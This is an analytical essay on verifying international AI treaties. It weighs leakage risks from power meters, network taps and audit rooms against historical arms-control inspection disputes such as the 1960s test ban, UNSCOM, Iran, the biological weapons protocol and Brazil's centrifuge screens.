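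A simple model shows how little the gap may depend on leaks. Suppose that a rival can learn a method by rediscovering it, reading about it or receiving a leak, and that each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any month. If the routes would take a, b and c months on average by themselves, the average wait for the first to succeed is

1 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The numbers in this example are invented. If rediscovery takes 6 months on average, publication 9 and a leak 12, the rival waits an average of 2.8 months for whichever comes first. Stopping every leak would lengthen the wait only to 3.6 months, because the rival could still rediscover the method or read about it in a publication. Adding a treaty monitor that would take an average of 60 months to reveal the method by itself would shorten the original wait by about four days.

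The result changes for a method that is hard to rediscover and that nobody intends to publish. If rediscovery takes 36 months on average and a leak takes 12, the secret lasts an average of 9 months. The same monitor would shorten that to 7.8 months, or by about five weeks. Developers with the best-kept secrets therefore lose the most from any new route for leaks, even one that rarely reveals anything.

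## Are fears of leakage through treaty monitoring proportionate?

The table below shows what each detail is worth to a rival, how else it gets out and whether monitoring would expose it, assuming the developer keeps its methods secret. The telemetry column covers only a building's power meter and counters on the cables that leave it. The last column covers whatever a Verifier would need to re-run part of the declared work.

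| Detail | Worth to a rival | Other ways it gets out | Would telemetry expose it? | Would captured records contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low | Estimates from price and speed | No | Yes |
| Training compute | Moderate, mainly for assessment | Estimates, sometimes several times too high | Roughly | Yes |
| Training schedule | Low for copying, brief value for attack | Cloud operators and staff | Yes | Yes |
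| Cluster layout | High for attack, low for copying apart from network know-how | Satellite images and permits for the site, staff for the rest | Approximate size only | Partly |
| Training data and filtering rules | High | Suppliers and staff | No | The data, and sometimes the rules |
| Training recipe | High | Staff and rediscovery, often slowly | No | Mostly |
| Post-training methods | High | The basic idea within months, details later | No | Mostly |
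| Weights | Very high | Theft, while distillation copies some of the ability | No | Yes |

A building's power meter would reveal none of the details most worth copying. The strongest reason to fear one is therefore that its readings could help a rival assess or attack the facility.

### The best case for fearing a power meter

A rival could learn little from one set of meter readings about how efficient a developer's methods are, even if it could also test the finished model. In the earlier worked example, compute was uncertain by a factor of more than six. If methods improve sixfold a year, that is equivalent to about a year of progress, so the rival could not tell whether the developer was a year ahead or level with it.

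A rival would learn more from years of readings, because some of the errors stay the same from run to run and cancel out when runs are compared. Suppose a developer trains a model in 90 days, and a year later trains another with the same test scores in 15 days on the same chips. The rival could conclude that the developer's methods had become about six times as efficient, even without knowing how heavily each run used the chips. Anthropic kept its estimates of algorithmic progress out of METR's published assessment, so it presumably considers this kind of number sensitive. The rival could still be wrong, because the developer might have switched to a shorter number format or trained the second model on the first one's answers. The meter also would not show which run produced which model.

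A long record also reveals habits. If a company had released its last five models about 80 days after a large run ended, a competitor could make a good guess at the date of the sixth. Frequent drops in power might show that a cluster keeps failing, which would interest a government checking whether its export controls had left the host with unreliable chips. Holding back the readings for six months would not help much, because habits change slowly.

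A state that is short of chips may fear having its weakness assessed more than having its technology copied. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a similar fear in Britain between the world wars. The great powers were discussing limits on land and air forces, and France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. The British Admiralty warned that inspectors might find out how low some of Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about what France would think, since Britain had promised to help defend it against a German attack.

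Monitored data centres may also run military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and a data centre can switch between them by loading a different model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes. If an air force planned its missions with a model in a monitored data centre, a surge in the live power readings might reveal an operation hours in advance. Delaying the readings would prevent that, but they could still show how heavily the air force relied on the data centre.

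The host could move such work to buildings outside the agreement. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information for an attack. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. But an exemption creates a loophole unless it is small. An exempt military hall with 10,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation could perform 10²⁶ operations, enough for a very large training run, in about nine and a half months.

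Finally, a sensor could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, and that the host take apart a random sample of the devices and physically limit how much data they can send. These precautions are probably enough for a power meter, because it doesn't have to touch the chips or the network, and the host could even build it and let the Verifier test it.

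### When monitoring makes a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation of why such fears can prevent an agreement. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to stop it. Both can save money by agreeing on a limit, but the agreement can hold only if monitoring is good enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, and doesn't reveal so much that the second state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

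Let t be the chance that the monitoring detects cheating. An agreement can work only if there is some t for which

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

Here t_min is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and t_max is the highest that the monitored state can safely allow. If t_min is greater than t_max, no amount of monitoring suits both sides. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without this trade-off, an agreement is always possible in their model, and monitoring never has to be perfect, because a state that benefits from the agreement has something to lose by cheating.

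Both limits depend on what the agreement covers. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and an inspector would have to look closely to tell the difference. The need for close inspection raises t_min. Other secrets kept at the same site lower t_max, especially if it is a military base or the government is generally secretive.

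AI has something in common with both cases. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, and Epoch AI measured the one at Horinger from satellite images. But the chips inside can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and satellite images can't show which. An agreement about what large data centres compute therefore needs a good deal of cooperation, though one about where they are might need little.

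The trade-off should be mild for a power meter on a commercial data centre. A rival would learn when runs took place and roughly how large they were, which would give it little reason to break an agreement it otherwise wanted. Baker and colleagues also address the worry that a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, replying that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is imperfect, because either country could have answered an attack on its bases with other nuclear weapons, and a data centre's owner may have no such deterrent.

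The trade-off becomes severe if the building does secret military work, or if the host's safety depends on rivals overestimating its strength. It can also become severe if monitoring exposes know-how. Coe and Vaynman's model concerns the balance of power, so it would not count a company's lost profits, but stolen training methods could shift that balance. If methods improve sixfold a year, a rival that gained six months of progress could do as much with 100,000 chips as it previously could with about 245,000. It would then have less to fear from the agreement collapsing, which is the situation t_max is meant to rule out.

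### Why designers want more than a meter

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement on its own. Three are technical layers, which use security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but they can leak too. An engineer in an interview might explain more than the interviewer asked, so Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to an agreed list. Intelligence agencies will continue their work whether or not a state accepts an agreement, so a host that refuses a meter would still be under surveillance, and its refusal might attract more.

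The designers doubt that a power meter would be enough. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to identify a chip's work from power use alone if the operator is trying to deceive the Verifier. Baker and colleagues consider such simple measures too coarse to complete any of the main checks. They would instead use detailed measurements to calculate how much work the chips did, then check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Even that calculation is hard, because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its capacity, depending on the workload and the software, and power use is not a simple guide to that percentage.

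*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, goes further and proposes capturing enough evidence to identify each separate piece of work the chips do. This is because Cankaya does not expect totals, such as the compute used for training, to be sufficient against a state that develops or uses AI covertly. States might also want rules that have little to do with totals, such as requiring models to reason in text that people can follow, allowing only approved models into use, or banning AI-run influence campaigns. A power meter cannot check compliance with any of these rules.

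Even a simple limit on training compute gets harder to check as methods improve. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips runs at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, and the Verifier can account for its work to within 10 percent. The Verifier should notice a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take up 32 percent of the work, but could miss a run of 10²⁵, which would take up only 3.2 percent and fall within the margin of error. A treaty that adopted the 10²⁵ threshold McCandlish proposed for regulators would have this problem.

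Baker and colleagues similarly expect devices outside the chips to work best early in an agreement, before the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls too far. The host therefore has more reason to worry about the monitoring that might follow meters than about the meters' readings. It might accept meters in good faith and find three years later that the other side wants taps as well. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring the host's consent to any new kind of instrument, but the Verifier would then have to accept that its monitoring might become obsolete.

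### Keeping the records from the Verifier

Once a scheme captures records, its designers have to stop the Verifier from reading them. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that human inspectors notice and remember things outside their task, whereas both sides can examine a program in advance to confirm that it keeps only what it needs. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Relying on physical access could get an agreement working sooner, but early inspections might then expose more than later ones.

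Harack describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran agreed code on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. The method relies on confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates data while a chip processes it. Harack considers this adequate for most commercial models, but doubts that it could protect state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China. A state could therefore, without contradiction, accept the method for a regulator's test of a company's model but reject it for treaty monitoring by a rival.

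For the harder case, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides have checked and whose computers can examine records without revealing them. They think a few years of serious work could make it possible to verify rules on what data centres compute. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where even five years of effort would probably allow only limited verification.

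Cankaya's preferred design builds on the earlier proposal for fingerprinting a cluster's traffic and keeps the records inside the host's facility. When the Verifier picks some hashes to check, the host feeds the matching originals into an audit room, which might be as small as three server racks and connects to the outside only through a few controlled links. At least three sets of computers inspect the material, including one trusted by the host, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree, and it passes through the host's own equipment, which strips out any signal hidden in the timing or in the light on the cable.

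The room would not have to check many records. If a fraction p of them are false and the Verifier checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the hidden run from the earlier example accounts for 3.2 percent of the records, 93 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching it, assuming every check works. That small number should not reassure a host much, because re-running even one stretch of training would mean bringing the weights and the code into the room where the check is done.

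The room's answers can also leak information. Cankaya warns that a compromised computer could be programmed to produce a wrong result. The computers' results would then differ, so the room would release no result, and the Verifier would learn one bit of information from the failure. Which check fails could reveal more. Suppose that the room performs 1,000 checks a day and a hidden program is designed to report that the developer's batch size is 34 million tokens. The program could cause a single fault on the 34th check. Both sides would see what looked like an ordinary error, but the Verifier would know the batch size to the nearest million.

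The same trick would be useless for stealing weights. The position of one fault among 1,000 checks carries about 10 bits, so leaking the 758 gigabytes of the largest K2 model would take about 600 billion faults. A well-built audit room could therefore protect a model's weights much better than it protects a short secret, such as a data mixture or a rule for dividing compute. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate, but doesn't specify a number.

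MIRI estimates that the parts for the defences would cost less than 1 percent as much as the monitored cluster, and that the two sides could tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second where the concern is a host smuggling data past the taps. Cankaya thinks they could tolerate practically no leakage in the other direction, from the audit room to the Verifier. The tolerances differ because a hidden training run needs a large flow of data between chips, while a few bits may be enough to leak a useful secret.

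The computers in the room are also hard to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and Cankaya says that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent about three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. Cankaya's design tries to avoid the problem by having each side trust only its own computers. The idea is sensible, but nobody has built the whole system or had skilled attackers test it, and Cankaya describes the design's treatment of possible attacks as under-developed.

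Cryptography might eventually replace the room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could show that a computation took place as declared without revealing its private inputs. But such proofs are slow. In one system that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Standard methods also require the host to publish the model's architecture, so they protect the weights but expose part of the recipe. A newer method hides the architecture too, but it works only for an older type of network and still reveals the model's approximate size.

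Some checks don't use the records at all. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the cables between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside the group and only a slow one to the outside. It could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to see the cables and return to check that nobody had changed them, but they would never need the developer's code. The method suits a data centre that only serves users, but it would not help inspectors check what happens in one that the treaty allows to train models.

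American and Soviet negotiators reached a similar compromise in the 1980s, when they were trying to ban a class of nuclear missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at almost any missile facility at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the eventual treaty relied on narrower inspections. At a Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the permitted ones' technical details. Inspectors gave up some chance of catching a violation so that the inspections would expose much less. This worked partly because they only had to recognise one kind of object. A forbidden training run would be harder to recognise because it can take many forms and its owner can rewrite the software to disguise it.

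### Two invented host states

Whether these fears are proportionate depends heavily on the country being monitored, as two invented examples show. Norland has plenty of chips and says so publicly. Its developers guard their methods, which are six months ahead of anyone else's. Veria has about 40,000 chips as powerful as an H100, but its rivals assume it has 100,000. Its developers' methods are ordinary, and they publish most of them.

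Norland has little reason to refuse a power meter. Its rivals can already tell from its released models that its methods are good, and a long series of readings would let them estimate only roughly how fast those methods are improving. If the developers still think that reveals too much, Norland could ask for delayed readings or for totals that combine several data centres.

A network tap is a much bigger risk for Norland. Suppose an audit room has a 5 percent chance each year of leaking a training method. If staff and suppliers would otherwise leak that method after a year on average, the room raises the rate of leaks by 5 percent. If they would take five years, it raises the rate by 25 percent. This comparison probably understates the risk from the room, because a breach could reveal a whole recipe at once, whereas a departing engineer usually knows only part of it. Nobody knows yet whether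 5 percent is realistic. Norland would be justified in refusing to connect the taps until its own experts had spent months trying to break into the room.

Veria would lose little know-how through a tap, because its developers have already published most of what the records contain. The meter is a bigger problem, because it would reveal that Veria has less computing capacity than its rivals believe. Rivals who believe it has 100,000 chips think it can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, but the readings would show that the real figure is closer to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Veria might then lose influence in negotiations, or an ally might no longer want to depend on it. An audit room can't solve this, because Veria's computing capacity is one of the things the agreement has to check.

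It might help if the two sides sealed the meter in a box that reports only whether the building used more energy in the past 90 days than the agreement allows. Veria's rivals would learn that it was under the limit, but not by how much. They would still want to know that Veria had no other large data centre, so they might insist on counting its chips. Veria would then have to decide whether its reputation for strength mattered more than the agreement. That reputation may not last anyway, given what satellite images already show.

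Veria's diplomats would also have trouble explaining their objection, because if they said a meter would reveal how few chips the country has, they would be revealing it themselves. It would be much easier to say they were protecting their companies' training methods, even though the meter would not expose any.

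## Has confidentiality been used as a pretext for refusing inspection?

No state has yet had to accept or refuse inspectors under an AI treaty, so the best evidence comes from arms control. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had much the same problem as the invented Veria. It had fewer long-range missiles than it wanted others to believe, and it objected to inspections because, it said, the inspectors would be spies.

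### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Instruments could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, they noted that unexplained tremors might lead to up to 100 inspection requests a year, even without counting the smaller ones.

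The Soviet delegates resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive dust. Scoville thought they feared the flights would gather intelligence. They eventually agreed that a country's own aircraft could fly fixed routes with foreign observers on board. Their fear had some basis, since Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane far inside the Soviet Union in May 1960. According to Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, a history by a participant in the later talks, the incident ended President Eisenhower's last chance of an agreement.

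The two sides then argued about how many inspections to allow each year. The West asked for 20 and the Soviet Union offered three, as Time reported in *A Bang in Asia*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that any more would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In late 1962, he thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, but no interpreter had been present. By early 1963, the West was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons from arms control for AI agreements.

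The four extra inspections would have made detection considerably more likely. Suppose that the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year and that five were secret tests (both numbers are invented). Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one test with three inspections, and a 55 percent chance with seven. The opportunities for spying would also roughly double, but the fourth visit would carry no special risk. The limit of three therefore looks more like a bargaining position than an estimate of how many inspections the Soviet Union could allow and still protect its secrets.

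In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered a compromise in which the United States would accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, as long as they could confirm where they were and move freely within a limited area. He also thought the two sides could make special arrangements if a tremor happened near a secret base. Khrushchev preferred sealed automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes. He had suggested three and agreed to move two of them to suit Kennedy, but the Americans wanted many more.

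In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman, the American envoy, reported their conversation to Washington in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev compared Western promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the person looked away.

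At the same meeting, Khrushchev offered to let Western inspectors watch railway junctions, airfields and ports in agreed zones for signs of a surprise attack, in return for similar access to Western territory. When Harriman asked about missile bases, Khrushchev said no. A year earlier, in a telegram printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador Llewellyn Thompson had written that Khrushchev feared the West would locate his missiles, but "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness".

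The United States already knew about much of that weakness. American satellites had photographed Soviet territory since 1960, and in October 1961 a senior US defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was in nuclear forces. Thompson thought it might help to let Khrushchev know what American intelligence could do. The three countries settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground testing continued for decades. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, Khrushchev had said such a ban was feasible because it avoided the question of inspections.

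Some Americans may have used verification as a pretext too. Daley describes a real way to cheat on a test ban, by setting off an explosion in a large cavern to muffle it. Opponents of a full ban could assume the worst about this method and treat any remaining risk as disqualifying. Goodby writes that by April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that did not let the United States continue small tests below a detection threshold, so more inspections would not have satisfied them.

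### When inspectors did spy

Khrushchev's warning came true in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and supplied much of its intelligence. Iraq complained that the inspectors were spying for the United States and Israel.

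UNSCOM intercepted Iraqi radio traffic because it suspected that certain security units were moving weapons and documents out of its inspectors' way. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so information that helped inspectors find a hidden file could also help someone find him. In January 1999, The New York Times reported that, according to US officials, American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later, The Washington Post described an operation that American intelligence had hidden from UNSCOM. The inspectors used radio relays to send pictures from remote cameras to Baghdad, and for up to three years American agents had used equipment concealed in those relays to listen to the Iraqi military.

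American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and their targets included Saddam Hussein's security units. Nobody has established publicly how much of the target list came from inspections. But the relays are strong evidence that a state can hide a spying device inside legitimate monitoring equipment, and that even the inspectors may not know. Baker and colleagues propose random checks on sensors to catch this kind of tampering.

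Iraq had begun to obstruct inspections well before this operation. In June 1991, its soldiers fired warning shots when nuclear inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and until 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme. In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise in which diplomats would accompany inspectors to presidential sites. Iraq agreed, but stopped cooperating with inspections that August. Iraq was right about the spying, but it also used the accusation to protect programmes it had hidden.

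The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade inspection results for it. Even so, Iraq did not let the new inspectors in until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

### Iran's charges against the agency

Iran has made a similar accusation against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, killing several nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. Iranian media also claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of scientists,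 citing documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel.

Outsiders have been unable to confirm that the documents are genuine or that they prove the claim. The attacks are weak evidence for it, because Israel had other sources. The enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for years. A 2007 Security Council resolution on sanctions named Fereydoon Abbasi, one of the scientists Israel killed in June 2025. Israeli agents had also stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The agency itself reported in May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents.

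Iran can reasonably fear telling inspectors where its enriched uranium is, even without proof that any of them was a spy. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent just before the attack, and much of it may have survived. If Israel or the United States learned the location from inspectors, either might bomb it. But the uranium could be made into several bombs with further enrichment, so the agency has an equally strong reason to ask where it is.

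Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation within days of the American strikes. In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions and the agency's board had passed another critical resolution. Neither event made inspectors more likely to leak information, so Iran was probably also using access as a bargaining tool.

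### The biological weapons protocol

In 2001, the United States rejected a proposal to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but has no system of inspections, and its members had been negotiating one since 1995. The chairman's compromise text would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and let inspectors visit some of them.

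In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), US negotiator Mahley announced the American rejection of the protocol and described the commercial risk of inspections. He said a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market and its potential profit, and the arrangement of its equipment could reveal what made it efficient. Capacity and equipment arrangement resemble an AI developer's chip count and cluster layout. Mahley accepted that the text included safeguards, but thought inspectors might still infer secrets from what they saw. He also worried that a company that used the safeguards extensively would look as if it had something to hide.

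The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, also opposed routine visits, though it was more open to investigations of a specific suspicion. Several governments had tested whether factories could protect their secrets during visits. Canada and the Netherlands, for example, held a trial inspection at a vaccine factory, and Britain held practice inspections at several sites. The governments generally concluded that factories could do so by controlling what visitors saw. The trials are useful evidence, but the visitors were friendly, and the governments that organised them mostly wanted a protocol.

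Trade secrets were only part of the American case. Mahley also argued that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that even the most intrusive inspections possible would not produce useful information. On that view, even a small commercial risk was too much to accept, and no confidentiality measure could have changed the American position.

The military also had secrets to protect. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) listed the American concerns as biological defence, commercial information and export controls. Six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment bought on the open market. The government called the projects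 defensive, but declarations under the protocol might have led other countries to ask about them.

Critics disputed that the risks outweighed the benefits. Before the rejection, the Arms Control Association called such a move "a stunning mistake" and pointed to the text's confidentiality provisions. Pearson, Dando and Sims described the American assessments as illogical in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). The talks soon collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Mahley had promised other ideas for strengthening the convention, but according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the United States did not explain them even when another delegation asked.

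*The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because some countries wanted to weaken the convention. Mahley quoted one delegation that wanted to delete the protocol's references to confidential business information, and said others wanted to abolish export controls. The United States was probably sincere in fearing for trade secrets, and other delegations gave it some reason to. But the other objections might well have led to the same decision on their own.

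### Why the chemical industry agreed

Chemical companies had similar secrets, but many supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The main American trade association helped shape the inspection rules during the negotiations and then lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Several thousand inspections of industrial sites have followed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidential information requires inspectors to collect only what they need, restricts who can see the results, and sets up a commission to settle disputes about leaks. The convention also provides for managed access when one country demands a surprise inspection of another. The host can cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is unrelated to chemical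 weapons. Inspectors can also set their chemical analysers to show only whether a sample contains substances on an agreed list, which keeps the rest of a company's formula hidden.

Mahley gave a good reason why this worked better for chemistry. Only a fairly small number of plants can produce the most relevant chemicals economically, and the chemicals are so toxic and corrosive that these plants need recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant would therefore be suspicious in itself. Frontier AI training is more like chemistry than biology in this respect, as long as it needs very large data centres.

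The US Senate ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that no sample collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. No country has yet demanded a surprise inspection under the treaty, so its rules for managed access have never been tested in a real dispute.

### Brazil's screens

In 2004, Brazil was about to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It built screens around the plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its lighter and heavier forms, and refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind them. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil said its centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors might steal the design. Inspectors could instead test the uranium entering and leaving the plant and take samples from the surrounding area.

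Squassoni and Fite explain in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil was worried about inspectors seeing the magnetic bearings in its centrifuges, and reportedly thought two hours' notice was too short to cover them. But the Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants, and the agency had a long record of protecting commercial secrets.

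*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in the journal Science, suggests another reason Brazil was so determined to hide its centrifuges: inspectors might have recognised a European design. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge company, was accused of selling designs to Iraq, and there was evidence that he had helped Brazil too. This explanation was never more than a suspicion.

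The screens also made verification harder. Brazil could connect the centrifuges to a hidden supply of uranium and enrich it while inspectors believed that the plant was simply less efficient than it was. The article puts the plant's planned capacity at about 200,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and the effort needed for one bomb at about 3,500. Suppose that Brazil could hide a tenth of the capacity:

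20,000 / 3,500 ≈ 5.7 bombs a year

The machines' efficiency was therefore both the trade secret and something the inspectors needed to know. A treaty that limits training compute could face the same problem with the efficiency of a developer's methods.

In October 2004, Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves, but not some other parts. The agency accepted a similar arrangement in November. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, was confident the arrangement would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets. According to Squassoni and Fite, the terms apparently let Brazil cover the bearings in the first part of the plant, required it to redesign the casings for later parts, and called for the agency to add surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the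 machines.

The settlement has lasted. Inspectors from the agency and from ABACC, the joint Brazilian and Argentine inspection body, trained together at Resende in December 2025 (ABACC, 2025). The two sides did not have to agree on why Brazil wanted the screens. Once inspectors could trace the pipes and monitor the gas, the covered bearings mattered much less, whether their design was Brazilian or stolen from Europe.

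### How to tell a fear from an excuse

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) helps explain why protecting confidential information sometimes leads to agreement. They studied nuclear proliferation, trade, war crimes and foreign investment. In all four areas, governments or companies had information that would help an international body enforce its rules, but feared the consequences of sharing it. When the body could keep secrets reliably, they shared more and cooperation improved. However, outsiders found it harder to check the body's conclusions, and states with good intelligence gained influence over it.

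Much of their evidence is about information on other countries' violations, so it applies only partly to a state that opens its own data centre. But it suggests a way to test whether an objection is sincere. As protection against leaks improves, a state that sincerely fears them should become more willing to accept inspection, while one using the fear as an excuse will tend to find a new problem. The cases above suggest four questions.

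| Case | Was the fear specific? | Were the facts already known? | Did the state accept a measure that answered the fear? | Did it propose an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958–63 | Yes, spying on missile sites | Partly, to American intelligence | For aircraft in 1958, but not for inspections in 1963 | Yes, black boxes |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Yes, and partly correct | No | Yes in February 1998, but only for months | No |
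| United States, 2001 | Yes, capacity and plant design | Some commercial facts, but not the defence work | No | Promised, but not explained |
| Brazil, 2004 | Yes, the bearings | No | Yes | Yes, tests of uranium entering and leaving |
| Iran, 2025 | Yes, a further attack | The bombed sites, but not where the uranium was | Briefly | No lasting one |

Accepting a safeguard that would catch a violation is better evidence of a state's sincerity than describing a specific fear or suggesting an alternative. Any competent diplomat can do either of those, and the alternative may not catch a violation. Acceptance is riskier for a state that is hiding a violation, because it could be exposed. Suppose that a sincere state accepts such a safeguard 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 30 percent of the time (invented figures). An observer who starts out giving the state a 50 percent chance of being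 sincere should raise that to 73 percent if it accepts and lower it to 22 percent if it refuses. Refusal is weaker evidence if the safeguard is new and untested, because a sincere state might also refuse it.

A state's claim of confidentiality is less credible if it already publishes the facts it wants to protect. For example, a government that tells investors the size of a plant has little basis for telling inspectors that the size is secret. But it may still have good reason to worry about revealing details of a fact it has published only in outline.

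A state can pass all four tests and still have a second motive, as Brazil may have had, or fail some of them and still have a real fear, as Iraq did. The tests are most useful for deciding what to offer next. If a state turns down protection for what it says it is worried about, negotiators should look for a reason it hasn't given.

### What governments have said about AI

Governments have said little in public about inspecting AI data centres, and their main objections have not been about secrecy. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He took the same position at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios objected to outside authority and did not rest his case on confidentiality, so this was not a confidentiality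 pretext, and a perfectly secure meter would not resolve his objection. If American officials later cite trade secrets to refuse a meter, this earlier position will be a reason to doubt that secrecy is their only concern.

The day before Kratsios spoke at the UN, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He gave no details. The United States had rejected the 2001 protocol partly because it thought biological inspections could not work, so it may now believe that technology has made verification workable. It would still have to decide what information such a system could collect about American drug companies and laboratories.

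China's nearest equivalent to an inspection dispute came in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals that exported AI chips be able to report their location, along with claims that Nvidia could shut chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

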